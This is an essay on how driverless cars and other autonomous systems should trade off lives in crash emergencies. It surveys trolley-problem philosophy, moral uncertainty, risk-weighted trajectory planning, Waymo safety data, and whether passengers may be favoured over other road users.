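# Moral uncertainty and disagreement about how autonomous systems should trade off lives in emergencies

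## The emergency choice and the terms used to discuss it

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a human deciding at that moment. The driverless car is the most familiar example. Such a machine may occasionally face a trade-off emergency, a situation in which every available action harms or seriously endangers someone, and who that is depends on the action. Somebody has to decide in advance how the machine will act, but people disagree about what it should do, and the main moral theories conflict too. The field is young. When writing *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) knew of no earlier published research on how a highly automated car should crash.

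The following case is invented and much simplified. The brakes of a driverless car carrying two passengers fail as three pedestrians are crossing the road ahead. If the car stays on course, it kills the three pedestrians. If it swerves, it kills one bystander on the pavement. If it steers into a concrete barrier, the two passengers die. The car has no other option, and the outcome of each action is certain. Nobody involved has done anything wrong, and the car has no information about anyone's age, job or health.

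Real crashes are messier, and some engineers and philosophers object that cases like this one will almost never occur. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, compares such cases to the experiment of sending spiders into space to see how weightlessness affects their webs. The experiment is useful even though spiders do not live in space, because it isolates one variable. Simplified crash cases isolate the moral choice by holding the facts fixed, so any remaining disagreement is probably not about the facts.

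### A decision made in advance

A human driver whose brakes fail has a second or two to react. Other people will mostly see the driver's response, even a bad one, as a reflex and will rarely blame anyone for it. In an interview on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Lin contrasted this with programming a car, which he called "pre-scripting the accident". Goodall points out that the car's software may interpret sensor data on the spot, but it turns that data into a manoeuvre using logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. Because the programmer was not under the same time pressure, Lin concludes that programmers and manufacturers take on a responsibility to decide better than a startled driver would. Handing control back to the human at the last moment does little to solve the problem. Lin cites simulator experiments in which people who had been reading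 or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain their grasp of the situation.

Two further differences matter at least as much as the extra time. The people who decide how the car will behave are not in danger when they do it, so they cannot plead panic or self-defence. They also decide for many vehicles at once, whereas a driver who swerves is responding to a single emergency. A firm that installs the same software in a hundred thousand cars adopts a policy, which other people can examine and object to before anyone gets hurt.

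*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) notes that machine learning, rather than explicit instructions, will determine how autonomous vehicles behave in new kinds of conflict. The chapter argues that the values that would rightly guide direct programming should, as far as possible, also guide the development of a learning system. That seems right, because engineers still shape what the car does when they choose its training data and objective, though they may find its behavior harder to foresee.

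The designer is whoever decides the system's behaviour in advance, including engineers, firms and the regulators who bind them. Users are a separate party unless they are given a setting to adjust. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, make a similar division when they trace a machine's reasons for behaving ethically to its designers, its users and society's regulators. They also warn against treating driverless cars as the whole subject, since many other machines will soon operate among people. For example, if a delivery drone loses power over a town, its software may have to choose between coming down in a busy market street and in a yard where one person is working, with no time for a remote operator to step in.

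### Where such cases come from

Philosophers discussed such choices well before anyone could build machines to make them. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described a pilot deciding whether to steer a crashing aircraft towards a less inhabited area. To make the numbers exact, she then described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. Most people think that the driver should steer towards the one and are appalled at the judge. Foot explained this by distinguishing negative duties, such as the duty not to injure, from positive duties to give aid. The driver has a negative duty to all six workmen but cannot fulfil it towards all of them, so he should do the least injury he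 can, whereas the judge would injure one man to aid others. Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, named the puzzle the trolley problem. According to Kamm (2024), she first used the name for the contrast between Foot's driver and a surgeon who would kill one person to save five. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then gave the choice to a passer-by standing at a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so the rule that killing one is worse than letting five die would forbid him to throw the switch. Thomson thought that he may throw it, and that Foot's explanation was therefore incomplete.

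### Three families of moral view

On consequentialist views, the right action is the one with the best results. The simplest version counts deaths, so in the brake-failure case swerving is best with one death, hitting the barrier is second with two, and staying on course is worst with three. When outcomes are uncertain, consequentialists can compare the average number of deaths expected from each choice. Lin imagines a car with one occupant that meets a school bus on a cliff road. Driving off the cliff means one certain death, while braking and hitting the bus endangers 30 people. If each of them had a one-in-three chance of dying, the collision would kill ten people on average, and driving off the cliff is better on this view whenever the average risk is above one in thirty. Consequentialists need not count every death equally, and some would give extra weight to a child with more years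 ahead of her.

Deontological views limit what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a good result. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Thomson considered a test for this, though she thought it too simple. It says that an agent uses the victim only if the rescue would have failed had the victim not been there. Her surgeon meets this condition because he needs the healthy man's organs. A car that swerves does not, because the pedestrians would survive even if the pavement were empty. By this test, the ban on using people does not by itself rule out swerving.

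A stricter duty not to kill might rule out swerving, depending on how one describes the designer's role. If the designer is in the position of Foot's driver, staying on course means killing three people, and swerving does the least injury. But someone may think the designer is more like the passer-by at the switch, with the brake failure as a threat already under way. Then staying on course lets three people die, while swerving kills a man who was safe, and a person who holds that killing is much worse than letting die will want the car to keep to its lane. Others defend hitting the barrier. Lin suggests that whoever brings an autonomous vehicle onto the road introduces the risk, and may owe it to others to absorb the harm. People who agree that there are limits can therefore end up recommending any of the three actions.

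Contractualists ask which rules people could agree to live under. In one version, people choose from self-interest without knowing which position they will occupy. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) examines an argument that derives a harm-minimising rule in this way. Six people are at risk in the brake-failure case. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a one-in-two chance of dying if the car stays on course, one in three if it hits the barrier and one in six if it swerves, so a self-interested chooser would pick swerving. Other contractualists ask whether anybody could reasonably reject the rule. The bystander could object that he was on the pavement and had no part in the car's journey. Hübner and White take this sort of complaint seriously. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that they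 find in Foot's and Thomson's early work ways to distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not, and argue that the distinction matters for driverless cars.

What a moral view permits also differs from what it requires. Everyone Thomson asked about the tram driver agreed that he may turn towards the one person. Some said that he must, while others felt uneasy about his turning at all. She thought the philosopher John Taurek, who questioned whether numbers should count, might have the driver flip a coin. Someone judging the case can say only that the driver may turn and leave the choice to him, but a designer has to decide what the software will do. A view that permits both swerving and staying does not settle that decision.

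### Uncertainty about facts, uncertainty about morals, and disagreement

Designers can be unsure both what will happen (factual uncertainty) and what is right (moral uncertainty). Foot noticed that the tram case leaves out factual uncertainty, whereas in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survive. Nyholm regards this as a major difference between trolley cases, in which everyone knows the outcomes, and actual crashes, which involve risks of unknown size. In the brake-failure case, the factual uncertainty would be about whether the pedestrians can jump clear.

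Goodall gives a formula that keeps the factual and the moral parts apart. For a trajectory $X$ with possible outcomes $x$,

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of an outcome if the car takes that trajectory, and $s(x)$ is the outcome's severity. The car should take the trajectory with the lowest total. If every death has a severity of 1 and every outcome is certain, staying on course scores 3, the barrier 2 and swerving 1. If better data then show that each pedestrian has only a 30 percent chance of dying, staying on course drops to 0.9 and becomes the best option, although nobody has changed their moral views. Crash tests and better sensors can improve estimates of $P$, but they cannot settle whether the death of a bystander whom the car steers into should count the same as the death of a pedestrian already in its path. Goodall calls $P$ the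 most technically complex part of the calculation and $s$ the most morally difficult one. The form of the equation is not morally neutral either, since someone who believes in absolute limits may refuse to add up severities at all.

Moral uncertainty is a decision-maker's uncertainty about which moral view is correct. A designer may know exactly who will die on each path and still not know whether steering into the bystander would wrong him. Philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The designer might have a credence of 0.6 in the view that the car should minimise deaths and 0.4 in the view that it must not be steered into someone who was safe. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord observe in *Moral Uncertainty* that economists and philosophers have studied decisions under factual uncertainty extensively but have neglected decisions under moral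 uncertainty. Experts can be morally uncertain too. By 2008 Thomson had come to believe, without any new information about the case, that it was a mistake to think the trolley may be turned towards the one person (Shaver 2011, *Thomson's Trolley Switch*).

Moral disagreement is a conflict between the moral views of different people, each of whom may be certain. For example, an engineer may be sure that an autonomous car should swerve to save the most lives, while a regulator is equally sure that no manufacturer may direct a vehicle at a person on the pavement. Neither is morally uncertain, but the car's software cannot satisfy both of them.

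Moral uncertainty and moral disagreement often occur together, since a designer who learns that thoughtful people reject her view may become less confident in it. But either problem can exist without the other. A designer who is certain that the car should minimise deaths has no moral uncertainty, but her passengers, the people on the street and the regulator may all think she is wrong, and she still has to explain why her view should govern a machine that can kill them. If nobody else had an opinion, there would be no disagreement, but a designer who was unsure which moral view is right would be no closer to knowing what the car should do. A method that helps with one problem may therefore do little for the other. An opinion poll can measure how people disagree, but it reduces the designer's moral uncertainty only if she has reason to think that popular views are evidence of what is right.

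Designers can choose the car's behaviour in several ways. They can score how strongly each moral theory supports each action, then average the scores, weighted by their credence in each theory. They can imagine delegates for each theory, allotted in proportion to their credence in it, who vote or bargain over what the car should do. They can follow public opinion, which surveys such as the Moral Machine, a very large online study of crash dilemmas, are meant to measure. They can give users an ethics setting that adjusts how the car weighs its user's safety against other people's. Or they can impose one common rule that ignores who the victims are, such as causing the fewest deaths, staying on course or choosing at random.

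## Whether rare emergencies pose a real design question

Many people who build driverless cars think that designers can ignore cases like the brake failure. They argue that a well-driven vehicle stays out of situations in which it must harm someone. They also argue that nobody can know before a crash who will die, and that the car's sensors cannot tell a surgeon from a burglar. They conclude that the car needs no rule about whom to harm.

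Engineers tend to stress the first of these points. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reports that David Twohig, formerly of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth because an autonomous car should never end up unable to prevent the accident. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016), a Google engineer named Chatham said that his team's cars had never had to pick between a stroller and a grandmother. A car in that position would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds before, he said, and "that implies that we screwed up". Ethics Alarms' blog post *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017) quotes Daimler as similarly relying on a "risk-avoiding operating strategy".

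Some philosophers also want to set trolley cases aside, though for other reasons. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, stress that real crashes involve risk, whereas trolley cases have known outcomes. Johannes Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that a car in such a case would have enough control to choose. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, calls the comparison a distraction. They would rather study the moral choices in ordinary driving, such as how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out.

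### What careful driving can prevent

Careful driving prevents many emergencies but not all of them, because vehicles take time to stop. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight. A car could guarantee safety only by predicting what everyone nearby will do while it stops. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every possible movement ends in a crash. They can make such states less likely on public roads but cannot rule them out.

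A car that treated every apparent threat as real would take evasive action many times a day, which is itself dangerous. Goodall gives the example of a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. Even if perfect automated cars replaced all human drivers, they would still encounter animals, pedestrians and cyclists. In 2000, American drivers had 256,000 crashes with wildlife alone.

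An unavoidable crash involves a trade-off only if the car still has enough control to affect who gets hurt. Himmelreich's objection concerns this condition. As Keeling (2019) explains it in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice will probably not face the dilemma, while one going too fast to avoid the dilemma will probably lack the control to choose. This seems a good objection to stories in which a skidding car can control exactly whom it hits. It works less well against the brake-failure case, since a car can lose its brakes and keep its steering. Control also comes in degrees, and a car that can only make one collision somewhat more likely than another still affects who is in danger.

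Waymo's recent trouble on freeways bears on how far designers can rely on avoidance. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on May 18, and the company then recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and updated the software. The cars returned to freeways in July. By November they were entering construction zones again, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo said the encounters on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so these were not trade-off emergencies. But Chatham's argument depends on the car noticing the danger a few seconds earlier, and a leading company's cars repeatedly failed to respond properly to workers' cones, even after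 the software update.

### Rare events in a large fleet

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had roughly 1,020. These are Waymo's own calculations, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, similarly counted 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million Waymo miles driven between 2021 and 2024.

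The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) claims that collisions involving a real choice between victims never appear in the news, let alone in court decisions. Waymo's 2026 figures do not identify any either, but they are badly suited to finding them. The federal crash reports behind the figures give the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo swerved away from a pedestrian and a cyclist fell while dodging the car, the comparison would not include the fall.

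Someone could search the written accounts that accompany the federal reports for cases where a car chose between victims. There are many accounts to read. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months, counting any physical contact as a crash. But even a good account would probably describe what the car did and include little about the alternatives its software rejected. The published totals contain no confirmed case of a choice between victims, but that is weak evidence that there has never been one.

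A clean record would not show much yet in any case. Suppose that a trade-off emergency happens once in every ten billion miles. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles, or 119 per ten billion, so these emergencies would be more than a hundred times rarer than road deaths. If they occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of at least one in $N$ miles is

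$$1 - e^{-\lambda N}$$

For Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that is just under 3 percent. But Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, which at the same rate would produce 300 emergencies. If better driving prevented 95 percent of them, 15 a year would remain.

The rate of one in ten billion is invented. If the true rate were a thousand times lower, the country would see one such emergency about every three years, and designers could reasonably spend their time on something else. Goodall points to the same enormous mileage and expects new situations that require ethical choices to "emerge steadily", but he does not estimate how many would be emergencies.

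Keeling thinks that trolley cases would matter even if they never happened. His reasoning is similar to Lin's point about spiders in space, but he compares the cases to the ideal gas law, which works well for many real gases although no gas is ideal. The comparison has a weakness, since nobody can check a moral principle against measurements the way a physicist can check the gas law. But it does show that a case isn't irrelevant just because it will never happen.

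Keeling uses an imaginary crash to test the proposal that a car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into him, he will die, but the crowd will be safe. A car programmed only to minimise harm would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling presumes that braking is permissible, and infers that something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A strict consequentialist would disagree, so "avoid harm" is itself a contested moral view.

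### Uncertain outcomes and imperfect sensors

Roff's main complaint is that trolley cases misdescribe how a driverless car works. The person at the switch makes one decision and knows what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions without ever fully knowing its surroundings. Roff expects cars to use a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car holds a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states of the road. It takes an action, observes what happens, updates the belief and acts again. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

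$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An autonomous system learning how to act in a trolley case would have to practise many versions of it, perhaps thousands, and somebody would have to tell it the right answer each time. Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". She adds that each moral theory makes the puzzle disappear. If killing is always forbidden, the numbers are irrelevant, and if only consequences count, the car should save the five people.

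That last step is hasty. In the brake-failure case every option kills someone, so a ban on killing does not determine which to choose. Nor does it help a designer who is unsure which theory is correct to know that each would be easy to follow. Roff is right that mathematics cannot supply the answer, but her own formula requires one. The reward $r$ has to include values for hitting a cyclist and for injuring a passenger, or the system has no basis for avoiding either.

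Nyholm and Smids make the more general claim that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that trolley cases are meant to help only with judging how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. His reply relies on the same separation as Goodall's formula. He adds that the description of an outcome can include whether the car killed someone or let them die, so the method is not limited to counting deaths.

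This reply works if designers may add up outcomes weighted by probability, which some moral views reject. Goodall cites the rules for radiation exposure, which minimise the total dose but also limit the dose any one person may receive. A designer who wanted a similar limit for road users would have to decide how much risk is too much for one person, and she could not learn this from a case in which everybody knows who will die. Nyholm and Smids are right that trolley cases leave something out, though this does not make them useless.

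Limited sensors do not remove the question either. A car that cannot recognise surgeons cannot give them priority, but it can still tell broad classes of road user apart, if imperfectly. An undated post on LexBlog states that autonomous cars will never ask whom to kill because they cannot know the consequences of a crash. Yet it then describes how Google's car ranks whom and what to avoid hitting, with pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles and then fixed objects. Ethics Alarms quotes Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google's research laboratory, as saying in 2014 that a car with no escape "would go for the smaller thing". Taken literally, his rule would steer a car away from a van and into a cyclist. Both accounts are second-hand and may not describe any software in use now, but they show how a rule that takes no account of individual identity can still put one group in more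 danger than another.

### The same choice spread over many trips

Most such choices will involve very small risks. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, call this the statistical trolley dilemma. They compare it to the bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle that makes collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. It may be impossible to show that the bar caused any particular death, but its effect appears in the statistics, and regulators can act on it. A car's position in its lane could have the same kind of effect. Goodall similarly argues that human drivers already make an ethical decision when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, because they are moving risk from one person to another.

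Here is an invented example. Cars can pass cyclists with a narrow gap or a wide one. With the narrow gap, 4 cyclists and 1 car occupant die per billion passes. With the wide gap, the car moves closer to oncoming traffic, and 2 cyclists and 2 occupants die. On any single trip the difference is far too small to notice. Over 10 billion passes it looks like this:

| Gap | Cyclist deaths | Occupant deaths | All deaths |
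|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wide | 20 | 20 | 40 |

With the wide gap, 20 fewer cyclists and 10 more occupants die. The designer must pick a gap even though no car in this example has lost its brakes, and the choice doesn't require identifying a victim or knowing how a particular pass will end. If an occupant's death counts $w$ times as much as a cyclist's, the wide gap is better when $2 + 2w < 4 + w$, or $w < 2$. Someone who counts all deaths equally will choose the wide gap, as will someone who wants the two groups to face the same number of deaths, but a firm that thinks it owes its passengers special protection might not.

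A car that is safer than human drivers for everyone can still leave its designer to decide who gets more of the improvement. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self Driving Cars*, the speaker says that manufacturers see themselves as programming cars to be safe, not as programming trolley problems. Waymo's figures give some support to the view that sufficiently safe cars avoid the question. Its cars had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists, so none of these groups seems to have been made less safe to protect another. But suppose that human drivers in the example would have caused 8 cyclist deaths and 3 occupant deaths per billion passes. Both gaps would then be safer for everyone than human driving, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

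### How a planner can score trajectories

Engineers have tried to make such choices explicit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner, software that selects the car's path, designed to consider how it distributes risk among people. The planner generates many candidate trajectories and predicts where other road users may go. For each trajectory, it calculates each person's risk by multiplying the estimated probability of a collision by the estimated severity of the harm. It then compares the trajectories using five principles: keeping the total risk low, giving priority to whoever would be worst off, treating people equally, considering who is responsible for the danger, and respecting a maximum acceptable risk.

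A simplified planner with invented numbers illustrates this kind of scoring. A car comes up behind a cyclist and can pass close, pass wide or wait. The second and third columns give the number of collisions per million such encounters multiplied by their average severity, with a death counted as 1.

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
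| Pass wide | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Wait behind | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Waiting is by far the safest option. But always waiting would delay the passengers and the traffic behind, so the designer adds a penalty for delay, say 3 points. If the score is only total risk plus this penalty, passing close scores 3.5, passing wide 4 and waiting 4.5, so the car passes close. The designer then decides that unequal risk is also bad and adds half the difference between the two people's risks. Passing close and waiting both rise to 4.75 while passing wide stays at 4, so the car passes wide. If she then cuts the delay penalty to 1 point, waiting scores 2.75 and the car waits. The car's choice changed with each adjustment even though the road, sensors and predictions stayed the same.

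Unlike a weight, a maximum acceptable risk rules out options before the planner adds anything up. If nobody may face a risk above 2.5, the planner rejects passing close, however low the total is.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp tested their planner on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Such a simulation can show that a planner can apply the principles in many situations and how its choices move risk between road users, but not that the weights are right. Its results also depend on the predicted probabilities and severities, which are hard to estimate for rare crashes. According to Clubic, even Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

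### Trade-offs that nobody chose

A planner is not neutral just because its designer leaves out the ethical terms. In the example above, a firm might leave out the term for unequal risk without ever discussing cyclists. That gives the term a weight of zero, and the cyclist then faces six times the occupant's risk.

The same can happen when a system learns to drive from rewards. Suppose engineers give it the same penalty for every collision. With the severities in the table, an average collision does 0.5 units of harm to a cyclist but only 0.25 to an occupant. The penalty per unit of harm is therefore twice as high for an occupant as for a cyclist, although nobody wrote that ratio into the code.

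A system that learns by imitating human drivers has no explicit penalties to inspect. If the drivers in its training data usually leave cyclists too little room, the system will probably do the same, copying their balance between the cyclist's safety and their own convenience. Engineers could still discover that balance by having the finished system overtake cyclists in many simulations and measuring the gaps. Once they knew about it, leaving it unchanged would be a choice.

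Waymo's recall may be a real example. According to Freedom Bunker, Waymo said in its filing that its cars could enter construction zones at speed because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the zone, or both. If the priorities were at fault, the software gave too much weight to one danger and too little to another, and construction workers were among the people exposed. Presumably nobody at Waymo had decided that this was acceptable. If the cars only failed to recognise the zones, the example shows a failure of perception and nothing about priorities.

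Roff accepts much of this. She writes that when a system has several objectives, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable, engineers must design a way to prioritise them or trade them off. She does not regard this as a return to the trolley problem. But when the objectives are the safety of different people, the trade-off differs from the trolley problem mainly in that the harm is less certain and the victims are harder to identify.

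### What is left of the dismissal

The critics are right about algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions, which some philosophers have proposed. One, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. Keeling, who defends trolley cases, concedes that the engineering objection is decisive against such algorithms, because a car will often not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival, and its software may not follow explicit rules. He thinks moral theory should instead explain what makes one outcome of the design better than another, and that engineers should use that explanation when they make technical decisions. On this view, the brake-failure case is a test of a designer's principles and need not appear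 in the software.

The critics also have a fair point about priorities. Goodall thinks the strongest argument against research on crash ethics is that anything that slows automation leads to more deaths. He replied in 2014 that the safety benefits were still speculative. They are less speculative now, at least for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, so a long delay would be harder to justify. But the argument is about when to put the cars on the road. Any car on the road already leaves some gap for cyclists, and the firm can examine and change that gap while the cars are running.

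So the dismissal gives designers good reason to work on prevention first and to stop imagining a car that looks up details about the people it might hit. But they still have to decide how much each person's safety should count. A designer who thinks an occupant's death counts three times as much as a cyclist's will choose the narrow gap and accept 10 more deaths in every 10 billion passes, and she needs a reason for that choice even if her cars' brakes never fail.

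## Why people disagree about whose life to protect

A designer deciding how much room a car should leave cyclists, or where it should steer if its brakes fail, needs a view on how much each person's safety should count. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using cases that don't involve cars. In the brake-failure case, the answer may depend on how many people die, whether the car kills them or lets them die, what the firm owes its passengers, who created the danger, and how much of their lives the possible victims have already lived. There are good arguments for considering each of these factors, but each also has awkward implications.

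### Whether the numbers count

Suppose a vehicle will kill three people if it stays on course and one if it swerves. Most people think the difference in numbers is a reason to swerve, even if they believe something else outweighs it. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that it is a reason at all. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek holds that, unless he has a special obligation to some of them, he has no duty to save the five.

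Taurek calls the one person David and, in one version of the case, supposes that the drug is David's own. Few people would blame David for taking it. If someone told him that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek thinks David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death is worse for David, and each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, a friend who owns the drug may save him too. If merely liking David is enough to release the friend from saving the five, the friend can't have had much of an obligation to them, because real obligations don't give way so easily. An army doctor with five dying soldiers, for example, could not give their drug to a foreign acquaintance just because he liked him more.

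Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning he has it because of what he himself would lose. A stranger handing out the drug would lose nothing by saving the five, so David's permission does not extend to her. Most people think a man may keep his own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. Parfit argues that if everyone else shared this man's permission, a rescuer who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything herself, would be free to save the arm. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but Parfit could think of nobody else who accepted the view behind it.

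Taurek also doubts that different people's losses add up, since no one suffers the total. Parfit answers that fifty headaches in one life can be worse than a migraine, and that fifty similar headaches in fifty lives involve about as much suffering. "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," he writes, denying that saving the five shows less concern for David.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up losses, that a rescuer should save the larger group. In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett (2009) explains their reasoning with a case in which Alan needs all of the available medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were ill, the rescuer could save either. If he may still save either side when Christine is ill too, as Taurek believes, Scanlon says she can complain that he is deciding just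 as he would have without her. Scanlon thinks that Alan's claim balances Bob's, so hers should break the tie. Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if he saves Bob. Kamm and Scanlon want her to make a bigger difference than that, but Doggett points out that insisting on it only repeats the conclusion they set out to prove. He seems to be right, though this doesn't show that Taurek's view is true.

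Taurek's reasoning has awkward results when the numbers are very large. Sanders considers a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion, in which a rescuer following Taurek's reasoning would toss a coin. (Doggett thinks Taurek would toss one himself but didn't consider it a duty.) Simply adding up harms has awkward results too. *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, by Kauppinen, describes a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or starting a rockslide that will crush a thousand parked cars. With enough cars, addition would favour injuring the cyclist. Kauppinen avoids this by adding up only harms serious enough to compete with the worst harm at stake.

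Taurek's argument is weaker against a designer than against a rescuer. David already knows that he is the one who will die. When the designer writes the software, nobody knows who will be in which position, and a person equally likely to be any of the six is safest if the car swerves. Staying on course therefore worsens everybody's prospects, which answers David's question. But this assumes equal chances, and someone who walks everywhere is more likely to be the bystander than the passenger. Munoz-Dardé also separates an individual's duties from social policy. She suggests that our intuitions about policy reflect how far each of us can make a reasonable claim on others, rather than the numbers alone.

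### Killing, letting die and software written in advance

The best argument that killing is worse than letting die concerns rights. If a surgeon could cut up a healthy patient whenever doing so would save more lives, nobody would have a secure claim to their own body. Kauppinen says that rights exist to protect people from being used in this way. Keeling infers that if Foot's explanation of the surgeon case is correct, designers have good reason to make cars treat killing and letting die differently.

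The distinction between killing and letting die may not apply to a programmed car. A driver who freezes has arguably done nothing, but a designer who programs a car to stay in its lane acts as deliberately as one who programs it to swerve. Every death in an emergency where the car must trade off lives may therefore be a killing by whoever wrote the software.

The distinction between causing harm and allowing it seems to hold even when the choice is programmed in advance. Suppose an engineer programs a sluice gate years before a flood. If the gate stays shut, the water will drown three people in a village. If it opens, the water will run down a dry channel and drown one person in a farmhouse. The engineer has to write an instruction either way, but keeping the gate shut still looks like letting the flood take its course, while opening it sends water at someone who was safe. The distinction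 seems to depend on where the danger comes from, and writing the instruction early doesn't change that.

In the brake-failure case, the danger comes from the car. The firm built it and put it on the road, so the firm can hardly claim that it merely failed to rescue the three pedestrians. All three options then look like killing, as they did for Foot's tram driver, and the distinction between killing and letting die gives no reason to stay on course. Keeling's skidding motorcyclist is different because the car did not cause the skid. If the car brakes instead of ramming him, it lets the pedestrians die. So a designer could accept the distinction but apply it only to dangers that her vehicle did not create.

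Kauppinen leaves room for a view in between. He says a driver who has lost control of the car has set a threat in motion but has not directed it at anyone. Perhaps it is worse to steer the car into a new victim than to let it roll on. But suppose the brakes fail on a bend, with the three pedestrians further round the curve and the bystander straight ahead. The car will now hit the bystander unless it turns its wheels and hits the three. It would be odd if the bend changed who ought to die. Someone could reply that following the lane counts as staying on course even when the wheels turn, but then who ought to die would depend on the road markings.

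### What a firm owes its passengers

Taurek accepted that contracts can create special obligations, and thought a parent may have such an obligation to a child, or a doctor to regular patients. A firm that carries people in its cars has a contract with them, and they have trusted it with their lives. Keeling mentions a manufacturer may have an obligation to protect its passengers. The case for favoring passengers is most appealing when other things are equal. If the car must kill either its only passenger or one pedestrian, and neither is at fault, protecting the passenger seems at least defensible.

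But a contract between two people doesn't remove a third person's rights. A bodyguard should take risks for his client, but he may not grab a passer-by to use as a shield. Giving passengers extra weight can have much the same effect. Suppose a passenger's death counts $w$ times as much as anyone else's. In the brake-failure case, the weighted deaths are 3 for staying on course, 1 for swerving and $2w$ for hitting the barrier. Raising $w$ above 1 changes nothing here because swerving already has the lowest score. But if a wall blocks the way to the pavement, the car can only stay on course or hit the barrier. It will stay on course if $2w > 3$, or $w > 1.5$, so if a firm counts its passengers double, its car will kill three people to save two.

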